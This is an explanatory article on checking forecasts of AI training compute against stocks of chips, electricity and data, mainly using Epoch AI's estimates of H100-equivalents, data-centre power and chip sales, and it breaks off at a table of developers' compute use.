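# Testing forecasts of AI compute and capability against stocks of chips, electricity and data

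## What does it mean to test an AI forecast against a stock?

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often start from a forecast of the computing used to train models. Developers build a large AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process a huge body of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers, or parameters, until it predicts that data well. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, so forecasters extend the growth of training runs a few years ahead and ask what the resulting models could do. Larger runs also need more chips, electricity and data, which people can measure. A stock-based consistency check calculates how much of each resource a forecast requires by its date, then compares that amount with what exists and what producers can add in time.

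One example is a forecast that Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, published in August 2024. The computing work in the largest training runs was then growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI extended that trend to 2030, when a single run would use 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, ten thousand times as many as went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. In physical terms, the run would need the computing capacity of about 16 million Nvidia H100s, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, for six months, and about 6 gigawatts of electric power while it lasted.

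The demand for data follows from two rules of thumb in the same study. Training takes about 6 operations for each parameter and each token (the unit of text a model reads, a little shorter than an English word). A model makes the best use of its computing budget with about 20 tokens per parameter. Together these give

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations therefore needs some 800 trillion tokens. The square matters when forecasts change. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, from September 2025, has a run of about 10²⁹ operations, half the size. Halving the run halves the number of chips, but the tokens fall only by about 30%, to 580 trillion.

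### Units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP measure an amount of work, and FLOP/s measures how fast a chip does it. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s when it works with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumes that real runs achieve 40% of the peak. At that rate, one H100 would do about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day and would need eight million years for the 2030 run.

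Because many kinds of chip are in use, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, a public database of deliveries, divides each chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100e. The unit measures rated computing capacity, but it is easy to misread as a count of chips or an amount of power. Sixteen million actual H100s would draw 27 GW, at about 1,700 watts each including servers and cooling. The forecast is 6 GW mainly because Epoch AI expected the chips of 2030 to do about four times as much work per watt.

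A comparison can also go wrong if it computes the need at one numerical precision and the supply at another. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers, so mixing the two rates introduces an error of a factor of two. Epoch AI's 2024 estimates of company holdings use 16-bit rates, while its current database uses 8-bit rates.

A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate of electricity use, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures the amount used. Drawing 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives the example of a 1.2 GW data centre, which uses about 10.5 TWh a year in continuous operation. The 2030 run, at 6 GW for six months, would use about 26 TWh. A separate Epoch AI analysis puts the largest runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 GW, so the 6 GW here is towards the low end.

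A stock is the amount of something at a given moment, such as the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A flow is an amount per unit of time. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them, or 2 million H100e, in the third quarter of 2026.

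### The accounting

The sum behind every check on a durable resource is short:

stock at the end = stock at the start + production − retirements

A forecast fails if it needs more of the final stock than someone could devote to the purpose, so the result depends on the assumed share as much as on the stock. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that the best-supplied developer could put about 26% of all AI chips into one run, with a range of 16% to 40%. It started from Google's estimated third of the world's chips and assumed that a developer would use 80% of its own chips for training. At 26%, a run that needs 16 million H100e implies a world stock of about 62 million. The implied stock is 100 million at 16% and 40 million at 40%. The shares used by different developers at the same time also cannot total more than 100%, so four developers could not each use 26% for a run.

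The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, says one company may own 10% to 40% of the stock. It cites a single study for this range, so the figure deserves less trust than its appearance in an official review might suggest. The share can also change. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, while much of the world's AI compute remains outside the top laboratories. A developer can outgrow the world for some years, but once its share is large, its growth depends much more closely on total production.

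Suppose the starting stock is 15 million H100e, the round figure in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Production then has to add about 47 million, net of retirements, to reach 62 million before the run begins. A six-month run that ends in December 2030 needs its chips installed by the middle of that year. The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the cumulative stock grows at the same pace, the stock in June will be only 63% of the stock in December. Delivered chips also wait some time for installation, so they have to arrive even earlier.

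Epoch AI counts all the chips ever delivered, without subtracting those that have gone out of service, although elsewhere it puts a typical lifespan at three to six years. For now, the omission makes little difference. With growth of 2.5 times a year, chips more than three years old make up about 6% of everything ever delivered, and chips more than six years old less than half a per cent. These shares stay small only while sales keep growing. If sales levelled off and chips lasted four years, the stock would settle at four years' production, and each new chip would merely replace an old one. A check on whether the boom can last should therefore subtract retired chips.

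When to treat a chip as retired also depends on the purpose of the count. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Many of those chips are still used to serve customers after that, so they belong in a count of the world's computing capacity, but perhaps not in a count of the chips available for the next record-size training run.

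### Text, chips and electricity

The identity above fits chips but not text, because training on a text does not use it up. A developer can train on the same page several times (each pass through the data is an epoch) and use it again for the next model, so it is a mistake to subtract last year's training data from this year's stock, as one would subtract burnt coal. Competitors can use the page too, so public text need not be divided among developers. The right test is against the total stock, which is the number of distinct tokens, times the fraction good enough to use, times the number of useful passes. Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed five passes and a fivefold loss for quality, which cancelled out.

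A chip survives a training run but can do only one job at a time, so a run's demand on the stock is the number of chips multiplied by the time it uses them. The run forecast for 2030 needs 16 million H100e for six months, or about 30 million for three, so the forecast can't be definitively checked against the stock without specifying the length of the run.

Power stations must generate electricity at the moment the chips use it, apart from what batteries can store. Demand should therefore be tested against generating capacity and the lines that connect it, because a yearly total is too lenient. The 26 TWh of the 2030 run would be about 0.6% of the 4,178 TWh the United States generated in 2023. But the run would draw 6 GW continuously at the sites where the chips are, when all American data centres together drew an average of a little over 20 GW in 2024. A raw count of capacity also overstates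 the spare power. The country had about 1,200 GW of capacity in 2023 and produced 477 GW on average, but much of the gap is solar, wind and water power that is not available on demand.

### Reserves and "years left"

Geologists and energy analysts made such comparisons long before anyone applied them to AI. Their standard tool is the reserves-to-production ratio. Visualizing Energy's *Is the reserve-to-production ratio for fossil fuels a meaningful indicator?* defines it as the quantity of a fuel in proved reserves divided by the annual rate of production. The result is in years, and people readily mistake it for the time left before the fuel runs out.

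The ratio of reserves to annual production has been a poor guide to when a resource will run out, because reserves grow. Our World in Data describes a reserve as only the part of a mineral resource that people have reason to believe exists and can extract at a profit. Discoveries and better methods enlarge it. In *Mineral Resources*, Meinert of the US Geological Survey attributes many mistaken forecasts of exhaustion to confusing reserves with "all there is". By the US Energy Information Administration's figures, for example, the world's proved natural gas reserves in 1980 equalled 48 years of production. By 2011 the world had produced more gas than the entire 1980 reserve and annual production had more than doubled, yet the remaining reserves equalled 58 years of production.

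Growth in use, by contrast, shortens the time a reserve lasts. A reserve of 100 years at today's rate lasts about 55 years if use rises 2% a year and 37 years if it rises 5%. The International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED) published mineral lifetimes at these two growth rates and at constant use. The effect is much larger at AI's rates of growth. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If use of a resource rose that fast, a 100-year supply at today's rate would run out in less than four years.

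The history of mineral reserves applies only partly to AI forecasts, because those reserves had decades to grow. Meinert, Robinson and Nassar (2016), in *Mineral resources*, reject forecasts that exhaustion will cause production to peak within 20 to 30 years, but they accept that short-term supply problems may arise. A check on an AI forecast for 2030 is about the short term. The Earth has enough silicon, but factories and power lines may not be ready in time, and a new transmission line in the United States typically takes about ten years. Over so short a period, the check can leave out supply that nobody has begun to build.

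### What a fail and a pass mean

When a forecast fails the test, the error may be in the forecast itself, the assumptions that turn it into a quantity of chips or tokens, the estimate of supply, or the estimate of the share that one developer can get. The failure shows that at least one of these is wrong, but not which.

The 800 trillion tokens are an example. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of text, so its own forecast fails on that text alone. It kept the forecast by dropping the assumption that models learn only from text and adding images and video worth roughly another 400 trillion tokens. This change may be right, but a forecaster can rescue almost any forecast by revising an assumption, so the new assumption needs evidence of its own. Epoch AI acknowledged that there was little research on whether training on one kind of data improves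 performance on another.

How serious a failure is depends on which supply estimate the forecast exceeds. Epoch AI estimated that 20 million to 400 million H100e might be available for a single developer's training run in 2030. At 20 million, the three-month version of the run fails but the six-month version passes, so a developer could respond by training for longer. A forecast that needed more than 400 million would fail more seriously, because it would exceed even the highest estimate.

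A pass means only that this resource does not rule the forecast out. Chips are no use without the power to run them, and the resource that runs short first, the binding constraint, sets the limit. Some tests are also so easy to pass that passing means very little. The 2030 run's 26 TWh passes when compared with a year of American electricity generation, but a run fifty times as large would also pass.

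Passing the test on every resource shows only that a forecast is feasible. Epoch AI made this point in 2024, when it said that whether developers would build at this scale depended on their willingness to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. In its 2025 report, it went further and argued that the growth is likely to continue to 2030. It based this on the good record of extrapolation over the past decade and the growth of developers' revenues, evidence that a count of chips or gigawatts does not provide.

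## How is a check built, step by step?

For chips or electricity, a check takes seven steps:

1. Choose the quantity to test and the date.
2. Convert the quantity into physical units, such as chips or gigawatts.
3. Estimate the total supply on that date.
4. Subtract what other users will need.
5. Multiply the remainder by the largest share that one developer could devote to the purpose.
6. Put a range on each input and calculate the range of the result.
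7. Compare the supply with the need.

Epoch AI went through all of these in its August 2024 study. Electricity gave the closest result, so it is the most useful case to follow in detail.

### How much power the run needs

The forecast is for the size of the largest training run in 2030. Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and released in 2024. Growth of 4.1 times a year for six years multiplies this by nearly 5,000, which gives the forecast of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

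Meta used 16,000 H100s. Each is rated at 700 watts, or 1,700 watts with servers, network and cooling, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW).

A run 5,000 times as large needs much less than 5,000 times the power. Epoch AI expected chips to do 28% more work per watt each year, which comes to about four times as much by 2030. Changing from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double the work per watt again. Runs would also become 20% longer each year, and a run that lasts three times as long needs a third of the power. Together these reduce the power by a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24:

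27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW

The longer run saves no energy, because it draws less power for more days. Llama took 72 days to train, so the 2030 run, which is three times as long, would take 216 days, or about seven months.

Starting from the 16 million H100s instead gives 6.8 GW for a six-month run, or 5.7 GW for a 216-day run. This agreement helps catch arithmetic errors, but it is not independent evidence, because both calculations use the same assumed efficiency gains.

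### How much power one developer can get

Epoch AI based its estimate of supply on the power drawn by all American data centres, which averaged a little over 20 GW. Data centres typically use only 40% to 60% of the power they are built to handle, so this implies a capacity of 33 to 50 GW, and Epoch AI used 40 GW. Capacity is the right measure because the 6 GW needed for the run is also a capacity, the most its hardware could draw. Using the 20 GW average would have halved the supply without changing the need.

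Epoch AI then assumed that capacity would grow 15% a year, to about 90 GW in 2030. Around 37 GW of the existing capacity served websites, cloud storage and other uses outside AI. If those uses grew 8% a year, they would need 60 GW by 2030. That would leave 30 GW for AI, ten times the capacity it had at the end of 2023.

The last step is the 26% share. Epoch AI derived it from holdings of chips and applied it to power as well, because it had better data on chips. The assumption behind it that a developer uses 80% of its own capacity for training comes from a short argument. Suppose that in 2029 a developer spends as much compute on serving its models to customers as on training. If training grows fourfold the next year while the 2029 models still need the same amount for customers, the total for 2030 is four parts training and one part serving. The supply for a single run is then:

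(90 − 60) GW × 26% ≈ 8 GW

The run needs 6 GW, so the forecast passes.

Epoch AI expected the largest single campus of 2030 to have between 1 and 5 GW, so this 8 GW would come from several sites. At 5 GW, a developer could complete the run on one site if it trained for more than 300 days. Otherwise it would have to train the model across several sites that continually exchange results. Epoch AI estimated that the network links available by 2030 would allow runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, so the links should be a smaller problem than the power.

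Single sites have since reached the low end of the campus range. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had about 1,037 MW of power capacity in November 2026, excluding cooling. Epoch AI estimates that two of the largest planned sites, Meta's Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater, will each have about 5 million H100e when complete. The 2030 run would need more than three sites of that size.

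### The same check for chips

For chips, Epoch AI first worked backwards from the run to the world total. It rounded the 16 million H100e up to almost 20 million and assumed that one developer could get about 20% of the total, so the world would need about 100 million. The unrounded figure and the 26% share give 62 million. Epoch AI's choices therefore raise the requirement by about 60%, and a shortfall of that size would be weak evidence against the forecast.

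Epoch AI described the 100 million as a requirement for manufacturing capacity, but its model adds up the output of successive years, so the figure is a stock. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, reaching 100 million at the end of 2030 requires net additions of 60 million during that year.

The forecast passes this test more comfortably. Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips made each year to grow by 30% to 100% annually, and each year's new chips to be 44% faster than the previous year's. A rough calculation starts from 2 million H100s in 2024, the upper end of the shipments then expected. Even at 30% growth, total production by the end of 2030 reaches about 180 million H100e. A 26% share of that is 47 million, almost three times what the run needs. If production stayed at 2 million chips a year and only speed improved, the share would be about 14 million and the forecast would narrowly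 fail.

Epoch AI's median estimate was that 100 million H100e could be available for a single run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The 100 million calculated earlier was the number required for the whole world.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

A single figure such as 8 GW doesn't show how uncertain the inputs are. The supply for one run is under 2 GW if capacity grows 10% a year and the share is 16%, but 53 GW if capacity grows 30% a year and the share is 40%. Epoch AI gave each input a low, a middle and a high value, fitted a probability distribution to those values, and drew random combinations of inputs. For power, this gave a range of 2 to 45 GW.

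It did the same for chips, data and latency, a limit set by unavoidable delays in the calculation. The ranges are 80% intervals, so Epoch AI put a 10% chance on a result below each range and 10% on one above it.

| Limit | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) | Compared with the forecast of 2 × 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 0.1 to 10 times |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 0.5 to 25 times |
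| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 0.3 to 1,000 times |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 15 to 500 times |

The forecast of 2 × 10²⁹ lies inside the ranges for power, chips and data. Because each range starts below the forecast, each resource has a more than 10% chance of preventing the run under Epoch AI's model. The range for power has the lowest bounds at both ends, and Epoch AI named power as the constraint likely to bind first. The range for data is the widest, mainly because nobody knows how much images and video can add to text.

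How to combine limits depends on whether a developer needs all the resources at once or can choose between alternatives. A run across several sites needs both power and network links, so the smaller limit applies. But a developer can also train on one large campus, and Epoch AI's power model uses whichever arrangement allows the larger run.

Inputs that tend to move together also need to do so in the simulation. Epoch AI set a correlation of +0.5 between growth in power and growth in chip production, because companies that invest heavily in one are likely to invest in the other. It also set a correlation of +0.5 between each of these and the length of the training run, because developers short of power or chips would train for longer. But that reasoning calls for a negative correlation, since it pairs slow growth with long runs. With a positive correlation, scarce power tends to coincide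 with short runs, which makes the simulated range wider than a negative one would.

### Why latency is a speed limit

Training uses data in batches. Many chips can work on one batch at the same time, but they have to update the model before they start the next. Within a batch, the data also has to pass through the model's layers in order. The shortest possible training time is therefore:

delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches

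Epoch AI estimated the delay at about 120 microseconds per layer for each batch. Most of it comes from eight successive matrix multiplications, with the chips exchanging results after each one. A model with 700 trillion parameters would have about 900 layers, so a batch would take about a tenth of a second. With 60 million tokens in a batch, training would take about 230 million batches and last about nine months. That run would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, and adding more chips would not shorten it.

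Additional chips could even slow training down, because signals in a very large cluster pass through more switches. For a cluster of 300 million H100s, Epoch AI estimated a delay of 400 microseconds per layer, which lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns.

The run forecast for 2030 is well within the limit. By the same formula, it would take at least eight days with a delay of 120 microseconds and at least 26 days with a delay of 400 microseconds, while the plan allows six or seven months. The distance between sites also matters little. On an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, each update would take about 110 milliseconds, which allows 240 million updates in 300 days, and the run needs about 14 million.

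Nobody can use up latency or store it, and one developer's run does not slow another's, so a latency check skips the steps that subtract other uses and apply a share. Developers can raise the latency limit only by changing how they train, for example with faster connections, fewer layers or larger batches, or by accepting a longer run.

### Which assumptions decide the result

The forecast passes the power check much less securely than the chip check. The following results come from changing one assumption at a time in Epoch AI's calculation.

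| Changed assumption | Need (GW) | Supply (GW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8 | Pass |
| Data-centre capacity grows 10% a year instead of 15% | 6 | 3 | Fail |
| Data-centre capacity grows 20% a year | 6 | 15 | Pass |
| Uses outside AI grow 11% a year instead of 8% | 6 | 5 | Fail |
| One run gets 20% of AI capacity instead of 26% | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| The run lasts 72 days instead of 216 | 17 | 8 | Fail |

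The growth rate of data-centre capacity has such a large effect because AI gets only what other uses leave. If capacity grows 10% a year, the total in 2030 is 71 GW instead of 90 GW, about a fifth less. Other uses still take 60 GW, so AI's share falls from 30 GW to 11 GW. For the forecast to pass, capacity must grow about 13% a year, only two points below the rate Epoch AI chose. Epoch AI also assumed that uses outside AI would grow 8% a year, when published forecasts ranged from about 8% to 11%. At 11%, the forecast would also have failed.

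The length of the run has an equally strong effect, but on the chips and power needed rather than on the supply. If runs in 2030 took 72 days, as Llama's did, the power needed would fall eightfold instead of 24-fold. The forecast would still pass the check on chips, because a 72-day run needs about 40 million H100e and the median estimate of the supply for one run is 100 million.

Training runs have turned out shorter than Epoch AI assumed, so they need more power for the same compute. AI's electrical capacity has also grown faster than Epoch AI assumed, so more power is available.

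### The 2025 report

*AI in 2030*, the full 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, forecasts a smaller run, of about 10²⁹ FLOP, that needs more power, about 10 GW. This time, Epoch AI calculated the power by extending the past growth in the power of the largest runs, 2.1-fold a year, instead of dividing a compute forecast by gains in efficiency.

Shorter runs can account for the increase. Epoch AI cited reports that training runs for leading models had settled at around two months. It also argued that a long run risks being overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and methods. Doing half the work in 60 days takes 1.8 times the power of doing all of it in 216 days, which raises 6 GW to roughly 10. That would fail the check because it exceeds the supply of 8 GW estimated in 2024.

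The 26% share looks doubtful too. Epoch AI found that 60% to 80% of developers' compute had gone to inference (running finished models), which leaves 20% to 40% for training. A developer could still move most of its chips to training when a large run begins, as the 2024 study assumed. But if a company with a third of all AI capacity used only 30% of its share for a run, the run would get 10% of the total, or 3 GW out of 30 GW.

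Actual runs were smaller still. By Epoch AI's estimate, a leading run in September 2025 used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it lasted, so runs could grow faster than capacity for a time. Epoch AI expected runs to grow four to five times a year and installed capacity 2.3 times, so a run's share would roughly double each year and pass 26% between late 2028 and late 2029. For runs to stay on trend through 2030, either installed capacity would have to grow faster or one developer would need a larger share of it than Epoch AI's central estimate.

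The 2025 report also relies more on synthetic data, which is text that AI models generate for training. Epoch AI had left this out of its 2024 estimate as too uncertain. In 2025 it expected developers to use up public human-written text before 2030 and to continue with synthetic data, images and video. It also treated investment as a central uncertainty, after mostly setting it aside in 2024.

### Comparing the 30 GW with later counts

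The 2024 estimate of 30 GW for American AI in 2030 now looks too low. In January 2026, Epoch AI calculated that all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 would need about 30 GW. It multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5 to include servers, cooling and other equipment. The figure of 1,700 watts per H100 is based on a similar factor of 2.4, so the two estimates measure nearly the same thing.

In the same month, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) put the power needed by the world's AI chips lower, at over 10 GW. Dividing 30 GW by 2.5 gives 12 GW, so the 10 GW figure probably covers the chips alone.

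The American part of the 30 GW is less certain. Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, assumed in their joint 2025 work that the United States had half of the world's AI capacity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the American share at almost three-quarters as of May 2025. These shares give 15 to 22 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's 2024 projection, which started from 3 GW at the end of 2023 and grew 47% a year, gives about 6.5 GW for the same date.

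Some of the chips sold were not yet installed, and few data centres run every chip at full power. But even if a third of the chips were idle or not installed, the United States would have had 10 to 15 GW in use, well ahead of the projected path. Arnold (2026), an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, also reports that over 23 GW of data centres of all kinds were under construction worldwide in September 2025, about three-quarters of it in the United States.

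The total for all data centres has stayed closer to the 2024 assumptions. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their electricity demand rose 17% worldwide that year, close to the 15% Epoch AI had assumed for American capacity. Demand from AI-focused data centres rose faster. This suggests that the 2024 study underestimated AI's part of the total more than the total itself, although the IEA's figure is for worldwide electricity use and the study's was for American capacity.

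The total may also prove too low. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* projects that data centres will use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% today. Those shares of average American output in 2023 would be 43 to 81 GW. The 90 GW of capacity in Epoch AI's study corresponds to average use of 36 to 54 GW, if data centres continue to use 40% to 60% of their capacity.

Forecasts for AI alone are higher still. Anthropic expects the American AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028, though as a large buyer of computing it would benefit from more power stations. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. Both are forecasts of demand, so using them as the supply in a check would only compare one trend with another.

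Existing capacity is a firmer starting point. If a 10 GW run uses 26% of US AI capacity, the United States needs about 38 GW in total, or 1.7 to 2.6 times the power that the chips sold by the end of 2025 would use. If the run uses 10%, the United States needs 100 GW, and its capacity would have to follow the trend until 2030.

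## How much AI compute exists, and who holds it?

Chip makers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so checking a forecast against the existing stock of chips means starting from an estimate. Epoch AI has built the most detailed public estimate, mainly by dividing a company's quarterly revenue from AI chips by the price of a chip.

### Counting Nvidia's chips

Nvidia chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. To estimate how many have been sold, Epoch AI starts with the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter for data-centre computing products. It subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services and divides the rest among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors about each product. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price.

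Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia sold about $23 billion of B300s, then its newest chip, in the third quarter of 2025. At $43,000 each, that is 541,000 chips. A B300 has 2.5 times the peak rate of an H100, so these chips added about 1.37 million H100e to the stock.

The price is the least certain input. Reported H100 prices in 2024 ranged from about $20,000 to $40,000, and some of Nvidia's revenue comes from complete servers, which raises the revenue per chip. If the assumed price is 10% too high, the chip count is 9% too low.

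Nvidia's shipment figures provide one good test of Epoch AI's model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips Nvidia sells for AI) and 3 million newer Blackwell GPUs outside China. His slide gave 6 million for Blackwell because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, which are about 8% above and 15% below Huang's figures.

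The two errors partly cancel when the chip counts are converted to H100e. Huang's figures come to about 11.6 million and Epoch AI's to 10.7 million, a difference of 7%. That is a good result for an estimate based on revenue, but the test is not fully independent, because Epoch AI adjusted its Hopper prices partly in response to Huang's statement. The Blackwell comparison is more informative. It suggests that Epoch AI overestimates Blackwell prices or assigns too much revenue to Hopper.

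### Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from Broadcom, so Epoch AI uses Broadcom's accounts to estimate how many Google has bought. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was about $20 billion in 2025, including roughly $13 billion from custom processors, of which $12 billion came from Google. Epoch AI estimates the price of a chip by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging. The newest TPU costs around $5,000 to make, so at a 60% profit margin Google would pay about $12,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same revenue.

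Estimates of chip stocks can be far off when there is no revenue figure to start from, as happened with Amazon. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips. It had used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two large campuses held about 1 million, then guessed what share of the total that was. It said it was relatively confident that the total exceeded 2 million. In February, Amazon reported 1.4 million. The estimate was 1.8 times that number. About 1.5 Trainium2 chips equal one H100, so the excess was some 700,000 H100e, less than 4% of the world stock.

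AMD said that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but it usually reports them together with ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI has to estimate the AI chips' share of the combined revenue before it can apply prices. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on other analysts and estimates about 800,000 chips in 2025, equal to 530,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's output at 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI also estimates sales by Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, and believes that chips from the makers it leaves out, such as Intel and Cerebras, provide less than 10% of the world's capacity.

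Epoch AI's 90% intervals for one chip model in one quarter mostly run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. The world total should be more accurate, since unrelated errors tend to cancel. But an error in the price of Blackwell chips would not cancel, because it would affect a large part of recent sales at once.

### The total so far

Epoch AI's January 2026 release put the stock at over 15 million H100 equivalents, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives about 20 million sold by the end of 2025 and 16 million running. Most of the increase from 15 to 20 million comes from a few more months of sales, because the data in the January release ended in late October for Nvidia and early November for Google. The number of physical chips was also about 20 million, but this is a coincidence, since weaker chips, such as older TPUs,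 offset the powerful new ones.

The stock was about 16 million H100e at the end of September 2025 and about 20 million at the end of December, so makers sold roughly 4 million in that quarter. If quarterly sales then grew 2.5-fold a year, makers would have sold another 19 million in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to about 39 million. With twofold growth, the total would be 37 million. Both totals are extrapolations. At the faster rate, world sales in the third quarter of 2026 would have been about 8 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Google's chips accounted for 2 million, which would be a quarter of those sales, up from a fifth a year earlier.

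On this path, the world's stock of AI chips would pass 62 million H100e in the spring of 2027. The 2030 training run would require a stock of that size if one developer could use 26% of it. The size of the stock therefore looks like much less of an obstacle than it did in 2024. A 26% share is harder to reach, since a leading run in 2025 used only about 2.5% of the installed stock.

### Why the growth rate fell

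In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. In October, it reported growth of 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months. Most of the difference comes from the starting year rather than from a sharp slowdown between the two reports.

The January analysis fitted a single exponential curve to all quarterly sales from 2022 onwards, so it averaged the boom of 2023, when buyers rushed to get H100s after the release of ChatGPT, with the slower growth that followed. The October analysis separated the two periods and found growth of about sixfold a year in 2023. The slowdown is already visible in the January data, in the third-quarter figures for Nvidia and Google.

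| Third quarter | H100e sold by Nvidia and Google | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 (Nvidia only) | |
| 2023 | 394,000 | 4.6-fold (Nvidia only) |
| 2024 | 1.0 million | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 3.2 million | 3.1-fold |

A gap in the data probably raised the January figure too. The database includes sales by AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, so the total jumps then. Epoch AI considered the effect minimal because these companies made up less than 10% of production up to that point. But the curve was fitted to quarterly sales, and these companies made up 25% of sales in the first quarter of 2024.

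Growth of 2.5-fold is also close to the 2.3-fold a year that an earlier Epoch AI analysis found for the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips since 2019, which makes 2023 the exception. There are some signs of a further slowdown in 2026, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between products, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July.

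Both of Epoch AI's growth rates are for quarterly sales. The total stock of compute can grow at a different rate for a while. In 2025, the stock roughly tripled while annual additions grew 2.7-fold, because little capacity had existed before the boom. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock's growth rate will approach theirs.

### Chips not yet running and chips worn out

A chip can't be used until someone installs and powers it. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery, and later that year that it took only weeks. The gap between sale and use can be longer, because Nvidia can record a sale when a server manufacturer takes the chip, before any data centre receives it.

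The delay before chips start running matters because the stock is growing so fast that much of it is new. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a three-month delay reduces the running stock by a fifth, and a six-month delay reduces it by more than a third. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, or 12 million if it is two.

Chip retirement matters much less while the stock grows this fast. The January database has about 1.6 million H100e sold in 2022 and 2023 together. If all those chips had failed by the end of 2025, the stock of 20 million would have been 8% smaller, which is less than the effect of a one-quarter delay in installation.

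### What the unit leaves out

An H100e measures only peak arithmetic performance, not memory capacity, memory bandwidth or the connections between chips. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but each counts as one H100e. A B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than a B200 and costs about $6,000 more, but both count as 2.5 H100e.

Chip prices reflect more than peak arithmetic speed. The H20, a cut-down version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules, counts as 0.15 H100e but sold for about $12,000. That is $80,000 per H100e, compared with about $25,000 for an H100. Chinese customers had few alternatives, which explains part of the premium but probably not all of it, because the H20 kept the fast memory that helps a chip run trained models.

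In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of chips' inference performance that accounts for memory and communication. By this measure, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long series of steps on a task, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Using H100e to check how many AI agents the world can run would therefore understate recent growth. H100e remains the natural unit for training runs, because forecasters state their size in FLOP. Extending the 4.6-fold rate for several years would be risky, since the index so far covers one year of growth and much of the gap between the two rates may come from a single change of chip generation.

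### Owners and users

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total, equivalent to roughly 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta owned about 10%.

Chip ownership is a poor guide to which developer could carry out a large training run. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use from the large cloud companies. Google and Meta own enough for several laboratories, but Google rents chips to outside customers and Meta uses many of its own to choose the advertisements and posts people see. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025. The last column compares its central estimates with the 16 million H100e then running.

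| Developer | H100e in use (millions) | 90% interval | Share of running stock |
|---|---|---|---|
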